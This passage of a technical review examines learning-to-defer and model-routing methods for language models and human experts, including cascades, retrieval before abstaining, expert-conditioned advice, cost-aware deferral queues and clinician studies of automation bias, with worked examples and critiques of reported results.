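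They also compared their router with three earlier ones on SQuADv1, using ALBERT-Base as the base model and ALBERT-XXL as the only expert. With no fee, all four reached 84.2% accuracy. With a fee, they report accuracy divided by cost:

| Fee | New router | Earlier routers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 12.16 | 3.36–3.37 |
| 0.50 | 3.04 | 1.68 |

The earlier routers' figures equal 0.84 divided by the fee, which is what a system gets by sending every question to the expert. These routers apparently did not respond to the fee. If cost means the fee times the share of questions deferred, the new router's figures imply that it deferred about twice as often at the higher fee, unless its accuracy fell by half. A cost-sensitive router should defer less often when the fee rises, so these ratios are weak evidence for the method.

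In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answers first. An 8-billion-parameter one takes over if confidence in that answer is low, and a human expert takes over if uncertainty is too high. To measure confidence, the system asks a model whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes". A Bayesian logistic regression, fitted to 100 examples, converts this probability into an estimated chance that the answer is right, with a standard deviation that serves as the uncertainty.

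They first tested the two models without the human, measuring how much accuracy each extra unit of computation bought compared with simply switching to the large model. The large model checked the small model's answers in one set of tests, and the small model checked its own in another:

| Change in accuracy gained per unit of cost | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
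| Large model checks | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | +6% ± 10 | −4% ± 9 |
| Small model checks itself | −4% ± 17 | −5% ± 12 | −14% ± 9 | −5% ± 9 |

The cascade brought a clear gain on ARC's school science questions, but only when the large model did the checking. It brought no measurable gain on the two sets of medical exam questions, although medicine is the field where a cascade ending in a human would be most useful. Routing failed where the confidence estimates were poor.

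When the human was included, the system was given the right answer each time it handed over a case, and it adjusted its thresholds as it went. Across 1,000 questions, its total loss was lower than either model's alone on three of the four datasets, the exception being MedQA. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, the 2025 conference version, adds the exam benchmark MMLU and again reports an advantage in most cases.

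These tests used the answer key in place of a human, so the simulated human was always right, and each hand-over carried a penalty of 0.1. The hand-over rule is also questionable because it relies on the standard deviation, which measures how precisely the calibration data estimate the chance of error, not how large that chance is. The system can therefore return an answer from the large model that is known to have only a 50% chance of being right. The training objective, as Fanconi and van der Schaar print it, counts every hand-over as an error and then adds the penalty, so calling the human would never be worthwhile under that formula.

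### Choosing the baseline

The size of these gains can depend more on the baseline than on the router. On HallusionBench, Jiang and colleagues' best per-input router improves on always answering by 0.188, but on always abstaining by only 0.103. They use the harder comparison in their main results.

Routers that choose among many language models face the same question on a larger scale. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes the benchmark's average scores:

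| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice of model | 48.79 |
| Best single model | 68.01 |
| Best router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.10 |
| Best model for each question, chosen with hindsight | 91.64 |

Much of the gap of almost 20 points between the best router and perfect hindsight may be impossible for any router to close. In the X-ray example, where one of two models is always right and nothing reveals which, perfect hindsight gives an average loss of 0.08, while the best possible router has a loss of 1.00. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) also identifies a statistical bias in perfect-hindsight scores. Picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to select one that luck has inflated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Making one choice per dataset is a form of partition routing, and its score of 73.10 is close to those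 of the best routers.

The best single model can benefit from hindsight too. Bhatti and Vaddina (October 2026), in *False Floors*, examined routers that send each request to the model least likely to produce a harmful response. They used 393 requests in seven categories, 44 models and pools of different sizes, and tested each router on categories it had not seen in training. They compared it with the best fixed model in the pool, chosen either on the test data or on the training data. The average rates of harmful responses were:

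| Models in the pool | 2 | 3 | 5 | 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed model chosen on test data | 0.187 | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| Fixed model chosen on training data | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Router | 0.223 | 0.181 | 0.139 | 0.082 |

With two models, the router is worse by 0.036 than the fixed model chosen on test labels and better by 0.007 than the one chosen on training data. The router also loses to the first and beats the second at every other pool size. Only the comparison with the model chosen on training data is fair, because nobody deploying a system has the test labels.

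Even this advantage came mostly from something other than routing. The median difference between the router and the fairly chosen fixed model was zero for every pool size. With two models, 98% of the average gain came from choosing a better fixed model, and with larger pools, all of it did. The router had learned which model was safest overall and usually sent every request to that model.

The benefit of choosing the fixed model in hindsight, using the test data, depends on the change in categories between training and testing. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the same requests at random, hindsight lowered the fixed model's harm rate by only 0.003 to 0.030, and the router beat even the model chosen in hindsight. On *LLMRouterBench*'s results, with its full pool of 20 models, hindsight made no difference. Bhatti and Vaddina's planned test found a clear effect of the change in categories on three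 of seven safety datasets. For the 44-model pool, the benefit of hindsight also shrank from 0.113 to 0.012 when they used only one of the two judge models instead of counting a response as harmful if either judge did.

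## Retrieval as a step before the decision

Answering, deferring and abstaining each end the case, but retrieval gives the system new evidence and lets it still choose any of the three. A one-shot loss matrix cannot represent this later choice, because its retrieve column contains only the loss from retrieving and then answering, regardless of what was retrieved.

### What the one-shot table misses

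Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of being right, every right answer is grounded and every wrong one is contradicted. Under the loss formula of Jiang and colleagues, answering has an expected loss of 1.05 and abstaining a loss of 1.00. Retrieval costs 0.10 in all and is equally likely to raise the chance of being right to 95% or lower it to 5%. The expected losses after retrieval, including its cost, are:

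| Chance of being right after retrieval | Answer | Abstain | Better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Average | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.65 |

A system that must answer after retrieving has an expected loss of 1.10, so a router that relies on the one-shot table abstains immediately, for a loss of 1.00. If the system may still abstain after reading the evidence, its expected loss is 0.65. The loss is lower because the evidence helps the system tell which cases the model would get right, although the model's average accuracy stays at one half.

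In general, if e is the evidence and r its price, retrieving first has an expected loss of

r + E[min over a of E[ℓ(x, a) | x, e] | x],

where a ranges over the actions that remain. The minimum is inside the outer average because the system chooses after seeing e. The one-shot table fixes the action at "answer" and averages afterwards.

Evidence is worth retrieving only if it can change the decision. Suppose retrieval is equally likely to raise or lower the 50% chance of a correct answer by s. If the system answers when the chance rises and abstains when it falls, the expected loss is 1.10 − s. Retrieval therefore beats abstaining only if it moves the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Evidence that moves it to 55% or 45% gives an expected loss of 1.05, compared with 1.00 for abstaining.

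Retrieval can also make it unnecessary to consult an expert. If an available expert is right 80% of the time whatever the evidence, deferring immediately has an expected loss of 0.515. Retrieving first, then answering if the evidence is favorable and deferring if it is unfavorable, reduces the expected loss to about 0.41.

A designer can keep the table by fixing a rule for what to do after retrieval, running it on the training inputs and entering the resulting losses in the retrieve column. In the two-action version, the entry is 0.10 for a right answer, 2.10 for a wrong one and 1.10 for abstaining. Row replication and per-action regression then work as before, although the quality of the new column depends on the rule that produced it.

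### The retrieve action in the four-action tests

The tests by Jiang and colleagues give little evidence about the value of looking things up, because their language-model systems had no outside collection of documents to search. On HallusionBench, A-OKVQA and FOLIO, "retrieve" was a second prompt to the base model, with instructions to list the objects, attributes and relations in the image, or the key facts in a logic problem, and then answer from that list. On SMS-Spam, "retrieve" was a nearest-neighbour classifier.

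A description can still help a model reason about what it has already seen, but on HallusionBench it made almost no difference on average. Retrieving on every question gave a loss of 1.136, the highest of the four actions, compared with 1.085 for answering directly. The second prompt's operating cost of 0.05 accounts for nearly all of the gap.

In these tests, the routers' features included the confidence of the retrieve answer, with no loss added for obtaining it. With the same feature, a router in the example above could abstain when that confidence is low at a loss of 1.00 instead of 1.10, which would lower its expected loss to 0.60. The tested routers could therefore use some of the information that retrieval produces, even though the table has no column for retrieving and then abstaining.

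### Choosing an expert and its evidence together

The same retrieved passage may help one expert and confuse another. *Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) studies a system that chooses both an expert and the extra information, or *advice*, to give that expert. The total cost of a pair is the expert's error plus the costs of using the expert and the advice. The optimal rule finds the best advice for each expert, which may be none, and then chooses the expert with the lowest total cost. An expert who would never be chosen unaided may therefore be the best choice with the right document.

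It seems natural to train one score that picks the expert and a separate score for each expert that picks the advice, using smooth logistic losses in place of the yes-or-no choices. Montreuil and colleagues prove that a broad family of such losses is inconsistent even with two experts and one source of advice. Take these expected costs:

| | No advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
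| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best choice is Expert 1 without advice. In the simplest loss of the family, once the advice scores are at their optimum, an expert with costs u and v enters the comparison as

−u log(u / (u + v)) − v log(v / (u + v)).

This is 0.325 for Expert 1 and 0.277 for Expert 2, so the system picks Expert 2 and incurs twice the cost it should. The choice depends on the cost of advice to Expert 1, even though no sensible system would take that option. If that advice cost 0.30 instead of 0.90, Expert 1's value would fall to 0.225 and the system would choose correctly.

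They give every pair of expert and advice its own score and train all the scores with the general Mozannar–Sontag surrogate. In the example, the cost margins are 0.80 and 0 for Expert 1 and 0.70 twice for Expert 2. The optimal softmax scores are 0.364, 0, 0.318 and 0.318, so the correct pair scores highest. The consistency proof still holds, but the targets still tend to be flat, since three experts with five advice options already make 15 choices.

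The failure comes from how these losses summarise each expert, not from making the two choices one after the other. A regression that predicted the cost of each pair would also find the 0.10, as would a system that first learned the best advice for each expert and then trained the router on the resulting costs.

The method assumes fixed experts, bounded costs and at most one source of advice per expert. Training uses the cost of every pair of expert and source on every example. The system must choose both the expert and the source before it sees the advice, so it could not follow the policy with a loss of 0.65 in the retrieval example unless the expert could itself decline to answer after reading the evidence.

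Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on FEVER, a benchmark of factual claims to check against evidence. The experts were two Qwen3 language models and DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller text classifier. Besides no advice, the options were the top one, three or five retrieved passages and a search with a reworded query. Accuracy, in per cent, varied with the pairing:

| Expert | No passages | One passage | Five passages |
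| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 33.4 | 41.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 33.2 | 42.9 | 42.3 |

With a penalty of 0.01 to 0.03 for using advice, the system had an average loss of 0.566, compared with 0.619 for ordinary deferral, which had no access to advice, and 0.626 for the best fixed pair. The system used advice less often as the penalty rose. At ten times the original penalty, it used none, and its loss was the same as that of ordinary deferral.

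Even with free advice, the loss was 0.555. Consulting an expert added between 0.03 and 0.05 to the loss, so the system must have been wrong on slightly more than half the claims. Ordinary deferral was right on at least 41%, although no expert was right on more than 34% without evidence. The experts probably favoured different labels, in which case the router did part of the classification by choosing among them.

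The comparison shows that access to evidence helps when a router can direct it. None of the FEVER baselines trained the two choices separately, so the comparison does not show whether joint training matters on real data. The experimental evidence against separate training comes from a synthetic test built to match the theorem.

### Correcting an answer after buying it

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) treat the expert's answer as information that the system can adjust, whereas in ordinary deferral it becomes the system's answer. They study numerical predictions made one round at a time, where the loss is squared error plus any fee for consulting the expert.

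Suppose the system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. An outside model follows the daily changes well but is always 3 degrees too high, plus a random error with variance 1. Its average squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, so a system that must use the answer unchanged should never request it. Subtracting 3 degrees reduces the error to 1. Adding a fee of 0.5 brings the total to 1.5, which is still well below 4.

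Write h for the system's own prediction and M for the expert's answer. The final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The system fixes the function Δ before it buys the answer and applies it afterwards. In the experiments, Δ is a cubic polynomial, which can remove a constant bias, shrink the disagreement or treat large disagreements differently from small ones.

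The system has to learn the correction while deciding whether the expert is worth paying. On the first day it may not have learned about the 3-degree bias, so the expert's cost looks like 10.5. If it then stops consulting the expert, it never collects the data that would reveal the bias. The Response-Aware UCB algorithm therefore estimates the error that the best correction would achieve, adjusting for the fact that past losses came from corrections still being learned. It adds a bonus for experts whose corrected error is still uncertain, and consults one only if the estimated saving plus the bonus exceeds the fee. For a new expert, it starts from a correction fitted to all experts together.

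The guarantee compares the system with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities but, like the real system, must choose the expert and the correction in advance. With high probability, the system's total expected cost over T rounds exceeds the ideal system's by at most a constant times √T log(T + 1). The bound on the average extra cost per round is nearly seven times smaller after a million rounds than after 10,000.

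The proof assumes known limits on the errors and on the disagreements between the system and the expert. It also assumes that the best correction follows a fixed linear model of the available features, and that the risks of asking and of not asking are linear in such features. Asking the expert must not affect the outcome, and the system must learn the outcome after every round. Weather forecasting meets these last two conditions, but a hospital system may not learn the true diagnosis until months later, if at all.

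The tests used one synthetic stream of data and temperature data from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. The new method had a lower average cost than seven existing ones on all four:

| Method | Synthetic | Melbourne | Jena | Delhi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response-Aware UCB | 0.0809 | 4.491 | 3.728 | 2.592 |
| Best of the seven others | 0.0832 | 4.614 | 4.022 | 2.637 |

All seven used the expert's answer unchanged, so the table combines the benefits of correction and better routing. When Montreuil and colleagues gave other routers the same correction method, one of them did equally well on every stream except Delhi, so most of the gain probably comes from correcting the answers.

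On the Jena data, as the fee rose to 50 times its original level, the share of rounds on which the system asked an expert fell from 96% to 0.1%. The system's advantage over the best alternative shrank from 0.31 to 0.008, as expected when almost no expert answers are worth the fee.

### Searching before abstaining, with a limit on errors

The procedure closest to the retrieval example comes from Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Their system is a judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct:

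1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty is at or below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web with the question and gives the judge the top three results.
3. The judge gives a new verdict. The system accepts it if the new uncertainty is at or below a second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Abstentions are meant for human review, which the tests did not include. The designer sets a limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts, such as 20%, and the system picks the two thresholds that accept the most verdicts within that limit. The designer does not set a penalty for abstaining or searching.

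To check a pair of thresholds, Badshah and colleagues count the errors on labelled calibration examples and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. If a pair accepts 500 verdicts and 80 are wrong, the observed error rate is 16% and the bound is about 19%, so the pair passes. If it accepts only 100 verdicts and 16 are wrong, the observed rate is still 16%, but the bound is about 23%, so the pair fails.

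The bound for a fixed pair of thresholds still holds after a retrieval step is added, because the question and answer still determine which verdict the system accepts. This assumes that calibration and later cases come independently from the same distribution and that a search keeps returning the same results. But the system chooses its pair by trying every one on the calibration data and keeping the one that accepts the most, which favours pairs that did well on that data by chance. With 1,000 calibration examples there can be a million pairs. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among them, leaving 5 in 100 million for each.

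The correction makes a large difference on the harder datasets. With Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the model under evaluation, and an error limit of 20%, the system accepted these percentages of verdicts:

| | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 59 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Retrieval, uncorrected thresholds | 100 | 100 | 74 | 82 |
| Retrieval, corrected for the search over pairs | 93 | 100 | 30 | 5 |

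The guarantee covers only the last row. Badshah and colleagues argue that this correction is far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same verdicts, and that a valid method could reach coverage much closer to the middle row's. In their tests, the average error rate with uncorrected thresholds stayed within the limit in every setting, but an average doesn't show how often a single calibration exceeds the limit, which is what the guarantee concerns. Most of the labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference, so the limit applies to disagreement with that model.

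Some of the gain from the second step does not come from evidence. Badshah and colleagues ran a control in which the judge received the retrieval prompt with no search results in it. On HotpotQA, coverage (the share of verdicts accepted) was 57% in this control, compared with 5% for the direct verdict and 74% with real search results. They write that coverage on HotpotQA was at most 7% in the controls without retrieval, which contradicts the 57% in their own results. On TriviaQA, coverage with the empty prompt was 83%. One possible reason is that an empty space for evidence makes the judge more likely to reject an answer, which would usually be right if most of the answers were wrong. Asking the judge whether its first verdict was correct raised coverage on HotpotQA only from 5% to 7%.

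Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later, when many of the top three pages had changed. With the old thresholds, the average error rate still stayed below every limit they tried, and coverage changed by at most 6 percentage points. A different task, judge or answering model would require a new calibration.

Retrieval increased the judge's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the dataset, and the second threshold lets the system abstain on those. But the first threshold triggers a search for every uncertain question, including those that no web page will settle. *Reject or Refine?* (2026) found, on 41,145 test cases, that deciding when to retrieve and deciding when to abstain require different signals. Simple scores based on the model's own probabilities were barely better than chance at identifying the questions that retrieval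 could help answer, with AUCs between 0.518 and 0.553. Routers that used those scores never abstained.

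## How far the adaptations keep to the aims of deferring to people

Neither Badshah and colleagues' tests nor the four-action tests used people as experts. Jiang and colleagues describe their two adaptations as "not drop-in reproductions of the original human-deferral objectives". They built the adaptations to find out whether other per-input routers would succeed and fail on the same benchmarks as their own router, and they do not claim that the original methods would behave the same way.

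For the method of Mozannar and Sontag, the main differences are:

| | Original method (2020) | Four-action version (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What training changes | The classifier and the deferral score | The router only |
| Who receives a deferred case | A person, simulated in the tests | A 7-billion-parameter model |
| What the expert may know | The input and facts the model lacks | The same input as the base model |
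| What the rule uses to decide | The input itself | 12 to 41 numbers, mostly from the models' outputs |
| Training data for each input | The correct label and the expert's prediction | The losses of all four actions and the models' outputs |
| What consistency promises | The lowest expected cost given the input | The lowest expected loss given those numbers |

The consistency guarantee carries over because its proof requires only a cost for each choice and averages over everything the system does not know. A designer could fill the "defer" column with a radiologist's results, and the proof would still hold if the radiologist had read patient records that the model never received. But the guarantee is weaker than before, because the router must treat two X-rays alike if they produce the same 41 numbers, even if the radiologist is good at one kind and bad at the other.

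Some of those numbers come from the expert's answer, so a radiologist would have to read every image before the router could decide whether to defer.

The four-action tests also don't include an expert's private knowledge. Mozannar and Sontag tried to imitate it on CheXpert, a set of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. They made a simulated radiologist more accurate on images that showed support devices, since the radiologist may know those patients' medical history. In one version, the radiologist was always right on those images and right 70% of the time on the others. Their system's best AUC was then 0.016 to 0.043 higher, depending on the condition, than the best from comparing confidences. They also hid the left part of every X-ray from the model, so that no amount of training data could replace what was missing. All the methods got worse, but the gap between them remained.

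The method of Narasimhan and colleagues changes less because it already trains the rejector with the base model frozen. However, the four-action version omits the method's first stage, which trains the base model with a joint loss. Both adaptations are therefore post-hoc, even though one is based on a joint method.

### What a frozen model gives up

Joint training was meant to let the classifier neglect the cases that the expert handles well and improve on the rest. Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of two kinds of X-ray, and its radiologist reads kind A perfectly but is right on only half of kind B:

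| | Kind A | Kind B | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the radiologist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General classifier | 70% | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Classifier trained around the radiologist | 50% | 90% | 70% | 95% |

Either system should defer images of kind A and classify images of kind B itself. The two classifiers are equally accurate alone, but the second works much better when paired with a person. If a router can tell only which kind of image it has, the system with the frozen general classifier cannot exceed 85% accuracy, whatever loss is used to train the router.

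Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea in 200 trials on artificial data. Each trial had two groups of points in ten dimensions, with random sizes, centres and spreads, and used 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing. The expert followed the best linear rule for one of the groups, and the classifier and rejector were also linear. Their system was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than one that compared confidences, with a 95% interval of 3.71 to 9.06. It did about as well as an oracle that was given the groups and trained its classifier only on the group outside the expert's competence.

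This gain required setting the reweighting parameter α to 0, but the consistency proof requires α = 1, so no version both specialised and had the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to the four-action router. The repaired loss of 2023 achieved both specialisation and consistency on artificial linear data, but it is harder to optimise.

The main support for skipping joint training comes from bounds by Charusaie and colleagues, which limit its advantage over *staged learning* (training the classifier for accuracy alone and then fitting the rejector) when the classifier is rich. For a linear rejector on 41 features, which has a VC dimension of 42, and a classifier with a VC dimension of one million, the advantage is at most about 0.004 percentage points. This figure makes staged learning look somewhat better than it is, because the bound applies only to the best-chosen families of functions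 and assumes perfect training on unlimited data.

Staged learning can also use data that joint training cannot. A hospital might have 100,000 labelled X-rays but one radiologist's readings of only 1,000 of them. Joint training has to fit both the classifier and the rejector to those 1,000, while staged learning can train the classifier on the other 99,000 and save the readings for the rejector. Charusaie and colleagues prove that this can improve the error bound if the family of classifiers contains the best possible one. In their CIFAR-10 test with few expert labels, staged learning beat a joint system that had first been trained on the images without expert labels.

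An expressive classifier may still need to defer to the expert, but the result implies that it can probably be trained without taking the expert into account. The nine tasks with human annotations from 2023 support this, since comparing confidences did best on six of them. Training in stages also has a practical advantage with large models, because adding a new expert requires a new router but no retraining of the base model.

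But this argument only partly applies to the four-action tests. Staged learning first trains the classifier on the task, whereas Jiang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model without further training, and it got a third of the HallusionBench questions wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning might have helped, as might training the model to complement the expert, but they tested neither.

### Accuracy, workload and fairness

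The 2020 experiments came closest to real people with CIFAR-10H, which contains labels from about fifty crowdworkers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by drawing one of those labels at random for each image. This annotator was right 95.22% of the time overall, and between about 91% and 98% depending on the class.

They had no human labels for the 50,000 training images. They therefore used half of the test set to train a model that predicted when the annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing expert data. A simpler version trained on the 50,000 images first and learned to defer afterwards. The averages over ten random splits, in per cent, were:

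| Method | System accuracy | Images kept | Classifier on kept images | Annotator on deferred images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate, expert data filled in | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.2 | 93.18 |
| Surrogate, two steps | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 | 92.77 |
| Comparing confidences | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 | 90.94 |

The first system beat the annotator working alone by about one point and halved the annotator's workload. Comparing confidences roughly matched the annotator's own accuracy with a fifth of the workload. For every 1,000 images, the first system made 12 fewer errors than comparing confidences but consulted the annotator 278 more times, or about 23 extra consultations for each error avoided. If each consultation counted as 0.05 of an error, the total loss per image would be 0.061 for the first system and 0.059 for comparing confidences. Neither system was tuned for such a penalty,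 so this doesn't settle which method is better, but the first system's higher accuracy comes partly from using more human time.

The hate-speech experiment looked at who bears the errors. It used 24,783 tweets and a simulated expert whose accuracy depended on whether a language model had classified a tweet as African-American English. Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap in false-positive rates, meaning how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226. The gaps with each kind of expert were:

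| Simulated expert | Expert alone | Comparing confidences | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally accurate on both groups | 0.031 | 0.45 | 0.294 |
| Less accurate on African-American English | 0.071 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Less accurate on other tweets | 0.084 | 0.15 | 0.231 |

With the even-handed expert, comparing confidences doubled the classifier's gap (0.449 before rounding), even though the expert had almost no gap. This could happen if the system deferred mainly harmless tweets from the other group, which the expert then cleared, and kept the tweets in African-American English that the classifier confidently but wrongly flagged. The surrogate did better with the first expert and worse with the third, so joint training did not reliably fix the problem. The two methods' accuracies were within half a point of each other for all three experts. Average loss, the measure used in the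 four-action tests, would not reveal such a gap.

### How people judge deferred cases

In all these experiments, the expert's answers were fixed before any system deferred. That is harmless when the expert is a frozen model, which gives the same kind of answer regardless of why it is called. But people may judge a case differently once they know an AI system has passed it to them.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this with 198 online participants, who had to decide whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each participant judged 80 images that a model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both.

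Participants were right on 58.4% of images when given no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect the message made people expect a hard image and concentrate. Showing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The drop came from images the model had misclassified, on which accuracy was 41.9% with the prediction alone and 50.6% under the other conditions.

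People also tended to do worse on the images that the model got wrong. Without seeing its prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified. The researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. Reweighting the participants' results to that mix gives them an accuracy of roughly 60%, so deferral would have gained only about two percentage points. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the messages would have the same effects with other data or more expert participants.

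*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a later study with clinicians, found a less welcome change. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, working from case descriptions based on real patients. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own standard treatment. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI system. At random, they saw either all of the system's predictions or only the correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong one.

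For the conditions on which the system withheld or would have withheld its prediction, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferring brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed about 11 points higher, which was statistically significant. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not significant. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions whose predictions they could see. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools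 and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the change. The researchers also found a problem with the case selection after collecting the data. And the system decided which predictions to withhold by checking them against the true diagnoses, which no real system could do. This makes the result more worrying, because missed treatments rose even though the system deferred almost exactly where it should.

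The rate of missed treatments was 31% when clinicians worked alone and 42% after a deferral. A router trained with the records of clinicians working alone in its "defer" column would therefore defer too often if missed treatments were the more serious error.

How accurately a person judges a deferred case can also depend on the other cases deferred to them. Pesenti (2026) shows in *Too Much of the Same* that standard deferral methods may defer a disproportionate number of cases from rare classes. In a study with 226 participants, people given a very unbalanced set of deferred items were less accurate on whichever class was in the majority. Pesenti tentatively suggests that people expect a more even mix, as students do in a multiple-choice test, and begin to doubt a long run of identical answers.

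This is a problem for the theory behind both the original methods and the adaptations. The optimal rule assumes that the expert's chance of being right depends only on the input. If it also depends on the message and on which other cases the router defers, a new router changes the expert's accuracy. The designer would then need to collect readings under the rule that the hospital will use, from people who know that the system has deferred, and might have to collect them again after changing the rule.

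*Predict Responsibly* and its successors also leave people out of every case the system does not defer. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) instead proposes that a person make every decision and the system learn only what information to show. This keeps a person responsible for every case, but it loses the time people save when the system decides some cases alone.

### Busy, costly and changing experts

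A language model can answer every training question and, with enough computers, any number of new ones at once, but a radiologist has limited hours. A fixed penalty for each deferral does not reflect how busy the radiologist is.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed cost of deferring with one that depends on the queue, adding the cost of the review to the expected cost of making later cases wait. The system defers when the expected cost of a wrong answer is higher than this total. If an error costs 1 and deferring costs 0.1 with an empty queue, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of being right is below 90%. If a backlog raises the cost of deferring to 0.4, it should defer only below 60%.

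The system must also learn how reliable the model is, but it can check an answer only by deferring the case and waiting for the review. If it overestimated the model's accuracy early on, it could stop deferring and never correct the estimate. The method of Saketos and colleagues therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level. In a run of 50,000 queries, five right answers in five reviews would give an estimate of only 7%, and 100 in 100 would give 88%. With an empty queue and a threshold of 90%, the system would still defer after those 100 reviews. The extra cost of learning still grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries if the accuracy at each confidence level is clearly above or below the thresholds.

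In a test on MedMCQA with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could finish each case before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they could not. The method assumes that experts are always right, which turns the problem back into Chow's, with a penalty for refusing that rises and falls with the queue. It therefore cannot account for a radiologist who is better at some images than others or who gets tired.

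Expert labels for training are scarce too. With several experts, the standard methods need every expert's prediction on every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that consults at most one expert per example. The algorithm keeps the routers that still fit the data well. For each example it picks an expert at random, and it is more likely to consult that expert if the remaining routers' losses for choosing the expert differ widely. It weights each result by the inverse of the probability of collecting it, so if it picks each of three experts with probability 1/3 and then consults the chosen one with probability 1/2, each result counts six times.

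DeSalvo and colleagues report the same accuracy as standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. Part of that saving is automatic, because with three experts, making one query per example takes at most a third of the usual number. Their bound on the number of queries assumes that at least one expert is right on every example.

Charusaie and colleagues propose first learning where a single human expert makes mistakes. They keep a set of candidate models of those mistakes, ask the expert only about inputs on which the candidates disagree, and use the result to predict the expert's performance on all other inputs. The number of expert labels needed then grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error, instead of roughly 1/ε² for random sampling. This requires that some classifier and rejector make no errors and that the expert's mistakes depend only on the input. A radiologist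 who uses patient records, or who reads the same image differently on different days, does not meet the second condition.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the pool of experts and their reliability change from one case to the next. The system scores every label and expert with a linear function, ignores experts who are unavailable, and receives feedback only on whether the choice it made was right. In general, its average extra loss compared with the best fixed linear rule shrinks inversely with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Under a further condition on the scores, four times as many are enough. If a radiologist's accuracy drifts and nothing in the input reflects the change, even the best fixed rule may be poor.

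To keep learning about every option, the system makes a small share of its choices at random from all the labels and available experts. With ten labels, two experts and a 12% share of random choices, each option is picked at random in 1% of cases. So 10% of all cases would receive a random label, which might be acceptable for sorting photographs on a website but not in a hospital.
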